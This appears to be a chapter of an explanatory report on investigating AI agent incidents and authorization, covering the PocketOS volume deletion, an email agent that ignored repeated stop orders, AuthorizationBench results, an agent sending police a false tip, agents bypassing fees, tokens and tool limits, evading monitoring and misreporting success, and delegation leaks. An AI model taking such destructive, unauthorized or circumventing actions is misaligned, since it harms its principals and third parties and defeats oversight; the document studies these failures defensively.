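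The choice of starting point affects the repair. Someone who starts from the deletion will add a check on deletions, but the agent will still be free to use any credential it finds. The next credential might give it access to an email account, where an agent can do a lot of damage without deleting anything.

The trajectory should also show how the agent chose the volume. The agent later wrote that it had assumed it was deleting a staging volume and had not checked whether staging and production shared a volume. If they did, PocketOS needed to separate the two environments. Otherwise, the agent picked the wrong volume, and separating the environments further would have changed little.

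### What each part contributed

The model came up with the plan to delete without being asked, when it could easily have stopped to report the mismatch. In the framework's terms, this was a decision-making error. If the agent's explanation is right, the decision also rested on an untested assumption about what the command would affect. Crane points out that PocketOS was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so the usual advice to buy a better one would not have helped.

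The harness gave the agent rules, but nobody has shown that it had anything in place to block the deletion. Crane says the agent broke both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. But the main rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it covered deleting a cloud volume only by analogy. Even a perfectly worded rule would have been text that the model could fail to follow. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can block commands affecting production, but Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had them on or which commands the agent could run without approval. This is the biggest gap in the public evidence. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

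The bad plan led to a deletion because the token had permission to delete volumes. Crane did not know that a token made for managing domains could do this, and complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which could be narrowed to one environment. Abdelwahab's specific list is more convincing on this point than Crane's general complaint. But apart from a separate permission system for third-party apps, the list includes no token that could change domains but not delete things, so a narrower token for the production project might still have deleted the same volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

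Railway's API, through which software sends it commands, carried out the deletion immediately. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API had no such delay. According to Abdelwahab, the API worked this way because automated scripts relied on it to carry out their commands. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

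The location of the backups made the deletion look much worse, though it didn't cause it. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, as Crane discovered from Railway's documentation, so one command removed access to both the data and the backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also held separate off-site copies for disasters. If so, the data was recoverable all along, and much of the 30-hour crisis happened because Crane didn't know about those copies and couldn't get an answer from Railway. PocketOS's choices also contributed, since the most recent backup it could use without Railway's help was three months old.

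Both accounts are partisan. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was promoting its safety features. The accounts are most credible where they go against the writer's interest. For example, Railway admitted that its API offered no way to undo a deletion, and Crane admitted that PocketOS had stored the token.

For each contribution, the investigator can ask what would have happened without it:

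| Change | Effect on the deletion | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at the mismatch and asks | None takes place | A powerful token in a file, for the next run to find |
| The harness holds the command for approval | Prevented, if the person reads the request properly | The same token, and an agent willing to use it |
| The token can change only domains | Prevented | An agent that uses credentials nobody gave it |
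| The API waits 48 hours | Reversible | A possible outage until someone notices |
| PocketOS keeps a daily copy with another provider | Not prevented, but at most about a day of data lost | Every other weakness |

Any one of several of these changes would have prevented the deletion, so naming a single cause is mostly a choice about whom to blame. The easiest change is often the best place to start, and for PocketOS that was probably removing the token from the file.

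### The agent's own explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action without being asked, and broken every principle it had been given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record".

The model's answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model generated it after the event, in response to an angry user, with the disaster already described in the conversation. A language model would be likely to produce a plausible apology in that position, whatever had led to the deletion. Some of the answer is easy to check. The command exists, and Crane found the quoted rules consistent with Cursor's documentation and the project's own. But only the record from before the deletion could support the claim about guessing.

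Reasoning that the agent wrote *before* acting is better evidence because it cannot have been adjusted to fit the outcome. It can reveal a false assumption or an openly stated plan. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

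An engineer can treat an agent's explanation of an incident as a hypothesis and test it. For PocketOS, the engineer could recreate the task in a sandbox, with a harmless token in the unrelated file, and run it many times. The agent's explanation that it confused the two environments would become more credible if it stopped using the token once the volume was clearly labeled "production", and less credible if it kept deleting the volume anyway.

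### What "rogue" hides

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had caused the deletion. "Rogue" is accurate in that the agent did something nobody had asked for, but it makes the agent sound like the whole explanation. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given. One person had created the token that gave it this access and left it in a file, and others had designed a service that accepted the token for deletions.

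The word "customer" in Cooper's phrase matters as much as "rogue", because it attributes the agent to PocketOS. Crane's post attributes the failure to Cursor and Railway. Brinsa instead separates three layers of control: the developer who sets an agent's default behaviour, the deployer who connects it to systems and supplies credentials, and the user who makes the request. "Developer" can mean several companies, and here it would include Anthropic, which trained the model, and Cursor, which built the harness.

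### Cause and legal responsibility

A cause is something without which the event would have gone differently, and the PocketOS deletion had at least five. Legal responsibility depends on causation and also on what each party had promised, what it knew, and what care it owed to whom. Crane's decision to store the token was plainly a cause, but a court might excuse it if Railway had given no warning of what the token could do.

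The agent itself cannot be liable. IMDA, a Singapore regulator, notes in a 2026 discussion paper that agents are not legal persons, and asks who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. According to the Solicitors Journal, there appears to be no court case directly on this question, although courts have generally attributed responsibility to the people or companies that designed, deployed or used the software.

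Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to talking about AI agents as if they were people and said that when a tool does what someone told it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers and strongly emphasizes audit trails. According to Brinsa, Ferguson added that such trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems following their instructions. In the PocketOS incident, however, no one told the agent to delete anything. Ferguson also doesn't hold developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service, because the case was based on what customers might do with the service. His remarks indicate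 how the FTC may choose its cases, but they don't bind courts.

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Chesterman opens with the July 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's systems had evaded technical controls during tests and broken into other companies' computers. The PocketOS incident looks closer to the mistakes the law can deal with. No one has identified a technical control that the agent defeated, and the dispute would probably depend on contracts and ordinary carelessness.

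US hacking law fits neither kind well because it requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human while "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the remaining gaps especially serious for companies that develop models. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. Liability would then depend less on whether a developer was careless and more on what caused the harm.

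A company needs much the same records to defend itself as it does to prevent a repeat. Zweifel-Keegan lists records of who authorised the task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced. For PocketOS, the token's permissions are now public, but the limits Cursor's harness enforced that Friday are not.

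## Checking whether an agent stayed within the authority it was given

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. In screenshots she posted, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed, Yue ordered it to stop three times within about two minutes, the last time in capitals, while the agent kept running a loop to clear out everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she had to go to the computer it ran on and kill all its processes. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) writes that it deleted the whole inbox.

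The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue thinks the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's context. She believes her instruction to wait was lost as a result. This is plausible, but only a log of what the model received after compaction could confirm it, and Yue was not certain herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Neither explanation accounts for why, after compaction, the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop.

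If Yue is right, the test inbox could not have revealed the problem because it was too small to trigger compaction. Putting the rule in one of the instruction files that OpenClaw inserts on every turn would probably have kept it in the context, but the model could still have failed to follow it. An email connection that could read messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox regardless of what was in the context.

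### Writing the authority down

Yue's agent is easy to judge because she said exactly what it must not do. Most requests leave this out, so anyone checking a run first has to write down what the request covered. Zhang and colleagues do this in AuthorizationBench, their set of simulated tasks, with an authorization contract that has three parts:

- **The instruction** is the principal's request, in the principal's own words.
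- **The completion criteria** are results that would count as doing the task. Any one of them is enough.
- **The out-of-authorization actions** are specific things the agent might do that the request did not cover.

A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it oversteps if it contains at least one of the listed forbidden actions. The out-of-authorization rate is the share of all runs that overstep, so a run with five forbidden actions counts once.

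In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it oversteps its authority by using the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The office manager could write a contract for the invoice agent in ten minutes. It would state the instruction, which is to pay the routine supplier invoices that arrive by email. The agent completes the task if it pays what the firm owes to suppliers on its list. It oversteps its authority if it pays £2,000 or more, or sends money to an account number that isn't on the list. While writing the contract, the manager would also see that nobody had told the agent about either limit.

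Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They took the cases from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They used language models to turn each case into a contract and then into a working simulation, with checks at each stage. One check confirmed that an agent could finish the task without overstepping, and another that the forbidden action was technically possible. The team then made 242 more tasks by changing either the setting, the stakes, or the pressure on the agent in an existing task. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks. One judged 94% of them well designed, and the other judged all of them well designed.

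### What pushes an agent over the line

Each task includes some pressure towards the forbidden action. Zhang and colleagues distinguish fourteen kinds, and the invoice agent could meet any of them:

| Pressure | Where it comes from | How the invoice agent might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | Principal | Nobody has said which invoices are "routine" |
| Two possible readings | Principal | "The March invoices" could be those dated March or those due in March |
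| An expired instruction | Principal | An old note says to pay the builder weekly, but the work has finished |
| Goals that conflict | Principal | "Pay everyone on time and keep £5,000 in the account", when the money won't stretch to both |
| Settings that conflict | Principal | A standing setting requires a second signature, and today's message says to pay now |
| Information from another session | Surroundings | The agent uses an account number left over from an earlier job |
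| Too much material | Surroundings | Hundreds of emails crowd out a limit stated at the start |
| A tempting neighbour | Surroundings | An overdue tax demand sits in the same inbox |
| An inconvenient proper route | Surroundings | Registering a supplier takes six steps, and a one-off payment takes one |
| A changed system | Surroundings | The bank's "schedule" command now pays at once, but the manual describes the old behaviour |
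| A changed social situation | Surroundings | A rival supplier has joined the email thread, so the usual reply to all would reveal prices |
| Friendly persuasion | Surroundings | A supplier writes that early payment would be a kindness |
| A planted command | Attacker | Hidden text in a PDF orders a payment |
| A forged permission | Attacker | A fake memo raises the payment limit |

Yue's inbox looks like a case of too much material. Only the last two rows involve an attacker, so a firm that checks its agent only for hidden instructions would leave the other twelve untested.

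### How often the agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, in three harnesses (OpenHands, OpenAI's and Anthropic's). They ran every combination on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The simulation did not block forbidden actions, because the team wanted to know whether agents would hold back on their own.

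Another model played the principal. It replied only when the agent contacted it, refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, and never mentioned the limits unprompted. A separate model judged the trajectories. A person independently judged 100 of them and agreed with that model on completion every time and on authorization 97 times. One of the disagreements was over a case that sensible managers could also judge differently. An AI agent told to send some performance dates to a booking agent also sent the venue, the city and the ticket tier. The person thought the AI agent had exceeded its authority, but the judging model treated the extra details as context.

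Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in OpenAI's harness with high reasoning. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each finished about 95% of their tasks, so completion rates alone would not distinguish them. The average overstepping rate hardly varied between harnesses, but some models' rates did. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. It therefore makes sense to test a model in the harness that will run it.

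More reasoning brought no overall improvement. The rate was 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one, a difference well within chance. But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant after correcting for testing four models. A firm could reasonably try the higher setting on its own agent, provided it measures the effect.

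Agents were not clearly more careful when more was at stake. They were tested on 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, or cause a loss such as money or data. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause such harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another comparison used 87 pairs of cases that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction or forged permission. One likely reason is that providers train models to resist planted instructions, while an overdue bill in an inbox looks like something a helpful assistant should deal with. The result suggests that defences against attackers leave a large part of the problem unsolved. It may also understate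 the risk from attackers, because the planted material was fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster can revise a failed message and send it again.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. In 24.3% of these 720 sets of three runs, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The failures therefore seem to cluster, so that an agent that oversteps once on a task is likely to do so again. This means testers can find recurring problems by running each real task a few times.

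### Why one in five is not the everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user can expect one in five delegated tasks to go beyond what the user authorized holds only for tasks like theirs. Each task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and contains a pressure chosen because it might produce the same mistake. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure comes from an attacker. Most everyday requests probably put much less pressure on the agent. If one in twenty of a firm's tasks contained such a pressure, and the agent overstepped in 19.2% of those and never in the rest, it would overstep in about 1% of all tasks. Nobody has measured what share of real tasks contain such a pressure.

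The simulation also lacked the technical limits that would stop some of these actions in a real firm. Other features of the test make the figure too low. The judge looked only for actions listed in the contract, so an agent could do something else nobody had authorized and still pass. Each run stopped after five minutes or 35 turns, so mistakes that build up over days, such as a bad note in an agent's memory, had no time to appear.

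Agents may also behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations with their behavior in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. So a model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may behave worse than it would in production. Hsu and Arnesen did not study AuthorizationBench, so their result can't be used to correct the 19.2%, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure outside the test.

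Records of real work give rates closer to those in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Selena Zhang of the research organisation Transluce (2026), examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. Some agents had merged changes into the main version of a program without authorization. The 2% figures cover only severe cases, and the behaviours differ from those in AuthorizationBench, so the two studies don't contradict each other. For someone who uses coding agents, the 2% figures are probably more relevant.

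### Actions nobody ruled out

A contract lists only the forbidden actions that its writer thought of. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions includes a case that a reasonable list failed to cover. On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not contain a description.

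Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the police a false tip, which their system marked as spam and nobody passed on to investigators. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

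The agent broke none of the listed prohibitions, but hardly anyone would accept that it stayed within its authority, since no one at Anthropic wanted to send the police false evidence about a murder. An instruction to try out web pages carries obvious limits that nobody writes down, and a longer list of prohibitions would still have gaps. Because the agent had access to real websites, it would have been safer to list what it was allowed to do, such as reading pages and filling in forms without submitting them. Such a list will sometimes prevent an agent from doing something harmless, but that would have mattered very little in a test on random web pages.

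In most of the other cases in Anthropic's report, an agent got around a restriction. Besides bypassing fees and access tokens, agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their own web-browsing tool. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also looked for a way past an obstacle.

In these cases it matters whose restriction the agent bypassed. Anthropic, as the principal, could have lifted the limits on the browsing tool if the agent had asked, but only the organisation that owned the website could have allowed the agent to take data from behind its paywall. A contract for an agent that uses the web should therefore also forbid actions that the principal has no right to approve.

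Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. Nothing in the published cases contradicts this, but Anthropic was judging its own models and withheld some details. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

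### Whether asking helps

An agent that is unsure of its authority can ask its principal. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the principal (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%).

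This association could arise in at least two ways even if asking questions has little effect on whether agents stay within their authority. An agent that notices a limit well enough to ask about it may already be likely to respect it. Some tasks may also make both asking and staying within bounds easier, and the adjustment did not account for the individual task. An experiment could settle whether asking helps by giving agents the same tasks and randomly assigning which agents can contact the principal.

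The timing of the questions also weakens the case. Agents contacted the principal at some point in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these they did so only after the first forbidden action. If an agent deletes fifty emails and then asks whether to delete the rest, the question may save the remaining emails, but the principal can no longer decide about the first fifty.

The link between asking questions and staying within authority also varied by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash seldom asked, but it overstepped in only 3 of the 143 runs in which it asked. GLM 5.3 at low reasoning asked more often, and it overstepped in 21.6% of the runs in which it asked, compared with 25.0% of the others. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore not a good measure of its safety. Gemini may have asked about the action that mattered while GLM often asked about something else, and reading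 the questions would help check this.

Unlike most real principals, the simulated one also answered every time, had precise goals and never approved a forbidden action. Real people may be unavailable, change their minds or approve requests just to move on.

### An experiment with real people

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people handle these decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and wrapping up afterwards. The day's tasks required eleven of the eighteen actions the assistant proposed. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

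Participants used one of three systems. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had already reviewed the eighteen actions, letting eight through and sending ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. In the third, participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

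One might expect people to be best protected by rules they had written themselves. The opposite happened:

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
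| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the group with the reviewing model is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most required actions went ahead.

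The rules gave little protection, mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked later, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Both actions in the private-information category were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know what would come up, however, so keeping the choice open must have looked sensible.

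Selection explains some of the high approval rate, because people who would have refused an action sometimes wrote a "never" rule and so weren't asked about it. But selection can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, since the actions that "never" rules stopped count as blocked. Yan's design can't show why people approved requests so often. Those who had just written rules may have felt they had already done the checking.

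Not all of these approvals were necessarily mistakes. A principal who agrees to an action has authorized it, and some of the seven were arguably useful. Even among people who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. But participants had also answered questions about some of the same actions before the day began. In 56 cases, someone who had said the assistant should never take an action was later asked to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they did. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

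The experiment lasted about eleven minutes, and nobody's money or private messages were at risk, so people may be more careful with their own accounts. Yan also assigned the last participants only to the group that wrote rules, to increase its size. Without them, that group had just 16 people, but the gap between it and those who approved everything was similar, at 25 points.

Another difficulty for a real product is deciding which actions count as spending or deleting. In the experiment, Yan set these categories by hand. She also built a working version in which a language model classified tools from their names and descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, this version failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Instructing an email service to refuse all deletions doesn't depend on such a classification.

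### Deciding what needs approval

Participants who had to review all eighteen actions took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, a manager could approve 40 invoices a month in little more than five minutes, which is a small amount of time to spend on controlling the firm's money. A coding agent that takes 500 actions a day would need over an hour of its user's time, in scattered interruptions. Even the participants who reviewed every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. That share could well be higher in real use, since people tend to stop reading requests that they nearly always approve.

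Agents should therefore ask about fewer things and make each request easier to judge. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient or the amount, so that users don't have to choose between allowing a whole category and deciding every case. For actions that can be undone, she proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Actions that can't be undone need a firm limit or a decision from someone who has time to consider them. The incident with Yue's inbox showed that the model should not be the only thing enforcing the requirement to ask.

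For the invoice agent, the bank connection could allow payments below £2,000 to accounts on the supplier list and hold everything else for the manager. On the morning of the forged email, the manager would receive a single request. If the request showed only "Pay the paper supplier £1,400?", the manager would probably approve it, because the firm does buy paper and the sum looks normal. The request should show the old and new account numbers side by side and note that the new one came from an email, so that the manager knows to phone the supplier before answering.

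## Checking how work passes from one agent to another

In the invoice example, the manager can learn that the new account number came from an email only if the subagent that read the PDF reports this and the orchestrator passes it on. The handoff has six steps. The orchestrator decides to delegate, writes a brief and passes on some permissions. The subagent does the work and reports back, and the orchestrator uses the report. Any of these steps can fail even when both agents are good at their own jobs. To find out which step failed, an investigator needs the trajectories of both agents, because the orchestrator often receives only the subagent's final answer.

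### Deciding to delegate

Delegation lets several agents work at once and keeps each one's context short, but it is less clear whether it also gives better results. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up simple facts, such as books' publication years and countries' growth rates. In one version, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator running on the same model had no web access but could send each item to a subagent that did. Each of the four question sets included facts from before and after the models' training data ended, which gave 32 comparisons.

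Orchestrators that had to delegate were less accurate than the single agent in 21 comparisons, more accurate in ten and equally accurate in one. Both arrangements averaged 77% on the older facts, but on the newer ones the single agent averaged 75% and forced delegation 66%. Orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate did no better, at 64%. They answered about a fifth of all items from memory, sometimes wrongly. The models date from 2025 and the questions were easy to divide, so the figures may not hold for current models or harder work. It is still worth comparing a team of agents with one agent on the same tasks before paying for the team.

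Sometimes an agent has to delegate because only another agent has the right tools. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company with eleven agents in six departments. Each agent could use only the systems its role needed, and the 300 tasks crossed departments. In some runs, the agent never handed the work over. One agent, running Qwen3.5-122B, had to send an email, schedule a meeting and ask the knowledge-base specialist to update an article. It did the first two, but then tried to update the article itself, without the tools to do it.

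An orchestrator can also pick the wrong agent. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built small simulated workplaces and ran ten models in each. In one, agents had to send a contract to a reviewer, and in 149 of 240 runs (62%) they bypassed the reviewer who had access to the relevant company policy. According to Ma and colleagues, routing can favour an agent's confidence over the capability the task requires. Of the changes they tried, removing time pressure reduced these mistakes the most.

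### Writing the brief

A subagent usually starts with an empty context, so the brief has to contain everything it needs and can't look up. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, an agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to handle an article but didn't include the text. The specialist asked for it, but the first agent ended its run without replying. In another case, an agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that didn't exist yet, so the tester failed. The first agent later created the branch but never resent the task.

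The best model in this benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 42%. Yet with strong models, the individual agents often did more than 80% of their own parts correctly. Some of this gap is expected when a task needs several agents to succeed. For example, if three agents each independently succeed 85% of the time, all three succeed in only 61% of attempts.

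Multiplying the success rates of individual stages doesn't fully explain the failures, though. In workflow tasks with three stages, agents got the first stage right 77.3% of the time, the first two 61.4% and all three 24.5%. When the first two stages were correct, the third succeeded only 40% of the time. The third stage typically involved sending messages, booking meetings and making another handoff. Some of these failures had causes other than delegation. In one run, GPT-5.4 used an email address where the calendar system required a calendar's name, received an error and carried on without creating the meeting.

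An orchestrator can also add wrong details to a brief. Asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which was wrong for the novel. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often added details like this, which were much less reliable for unfamiliar books. When GPT-5 had to delegate and its brief named the type of work, such as a novel or a film, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for newer ones.

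A single agent can make the same mistake in a search query, but it still has the original question in its context when the results come back, while the subagent has only the altered version. In one run, GPT-5 told a subagent to look for a film. The right novel appeared three times in its search results, but the subagent still guessed a release year of 1913.

A rule against adding details would also remove helpful ones, such as the name of *Sebring*'s author, which helped one subagent find the right book. It may be better to quote the principal's request word for word in every brief and mark the orchestrator's additions as guesses. This would also make the trajectory easier to check afterwards.

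Outside text can also gain authority when an orchestrator briefs a subagent. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how material that the orchestrator received as a tool result can reach the subagent as part of its instructions.

### Passing on permissions

Suppose a company's support agent can't read staff appraisals but its HR agent can. An employee asks the support agent for a colleague's rating. The support agent forwards the question, the HR agent looks up the rating using its own permission, and the support agent passes on the answer. Every permission check passed, but the employee still got a rating the company meant to keep private. The HR agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

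Ma and colleagues tested this kind of request in 90 runs, across three kinds of data. In 70 runs (78%), restricted information reached someone with no right to it. The specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The agent in the middle passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures it received. In the 30 runs that involved HR records, salaries never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21. Models may have learned to treat salaries as private more consistently than ratings.

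Scoped delegation is supposed to prevent this. The principal grants the first agent a set of permissions for the task, and each agent can pass on only some or all of the permissions it received. The last agent may do only what both the permissions it received and its own permissions allow. An agent that lacks a permission then gains nothing by asking an agent that has it, because the request carries only the asking agent's authority. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, use the established term "attenuation" for this narrowing.

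Common ways of granting access don't handle chains of agents well. OAuth is the standard that lets someone connect an app to an online account without sharing the password. The app receives a token listing what it may do. Ibrahim and Li point out that this list stays fixed once the token exists, and that a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside each other. They propose that the system check every action against the agent's identity, the chain of delegations behind it and conditions such as an expiry time. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly requires that every step's authority be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human. This matters because a brief can include a false claim that the manager has approved the work.

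A fix along these lines worked in Ma and colleagues' simulation. After they changed the workflow so that it passed the requester's verified permissions along with the request, no restricted information got out in 20 new runs, and the agents still responded to the task in all 20. The drop from 78% is far too large to be chance, but with only 20 runs the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the team tested this fix on only one model.

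Stricter checks can also block legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system, built outside the model, in which permissions and budgets can only shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. The system also compares each request with earlier ones, since two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. The checks took less than a millisecond, but the agents' usefulness on a standard set of tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A firm could accept that loss for agents that make payments but not for agents that draft emails.

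A company that runs every agent in the chain can make these changes by itself. Reid and colleagues note that it can no longer do so once its agents work with those of other organisations, and that it then needs common rules.

Even well-designed permissions don't determine which agent should do a job. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) considers agents that have different assignments but share the same systems, so one agent can change what another is responsible for. Companies can't simply narrow each agent's permissions to match its assignment, because assignments may change every hour, while permissions are broad and slow to change. An investigator therefore needs a record of which agent had which job at the time, as well as the permission settings.

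### Sharing one spending limit

Money needs an extra rule, because total spending can exceed the original limit even when no agent receives more authority than the one delegating to it. Suppose a principal gives an orchestrator 5,000 euros to organise a company event. The orchestrator assigns travel, the venue and catering to three subagents and tells each that it may spend up to 5,000 euros. If each spends its full allowance, the company pays 15,000 euros, though no agent has broken its own limit. If each subagent then gives the same limit to three more agents, those nine can spend 45,000 euros.

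Proving that a limit is genuine doesn't solve this. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for showing what someone has delegated to an agent, treats a budget as a ceiling on each token and doesn't keep a running balance, so whoever runs the agents has to track the total separately.

Ma and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulated customer service department. Five agents with different roles could each compensate a customer within their own limits, and company policy capped the customer's total at $40. The customers still received their service, but the agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%), including at least one run with every model. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they checked less often and paid out more when under stronger pressure to meet performance targets.

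The event organiser could arrange the budget in three ways:

| Arrangement | Most the three subagents can spend | Drawback |
|---|---:|---|
| Each gets a copy of the limit | €15,000 | The principal's limit means little |
| The orchestrator divides the money, say €2,000, €2,000 and €1,000 | €5,000 | Catering may run short while travel has money left |
| All three draw on one balance and reserve money before paying | €5,000 | Nobody can pay if the shared record is unavailable |

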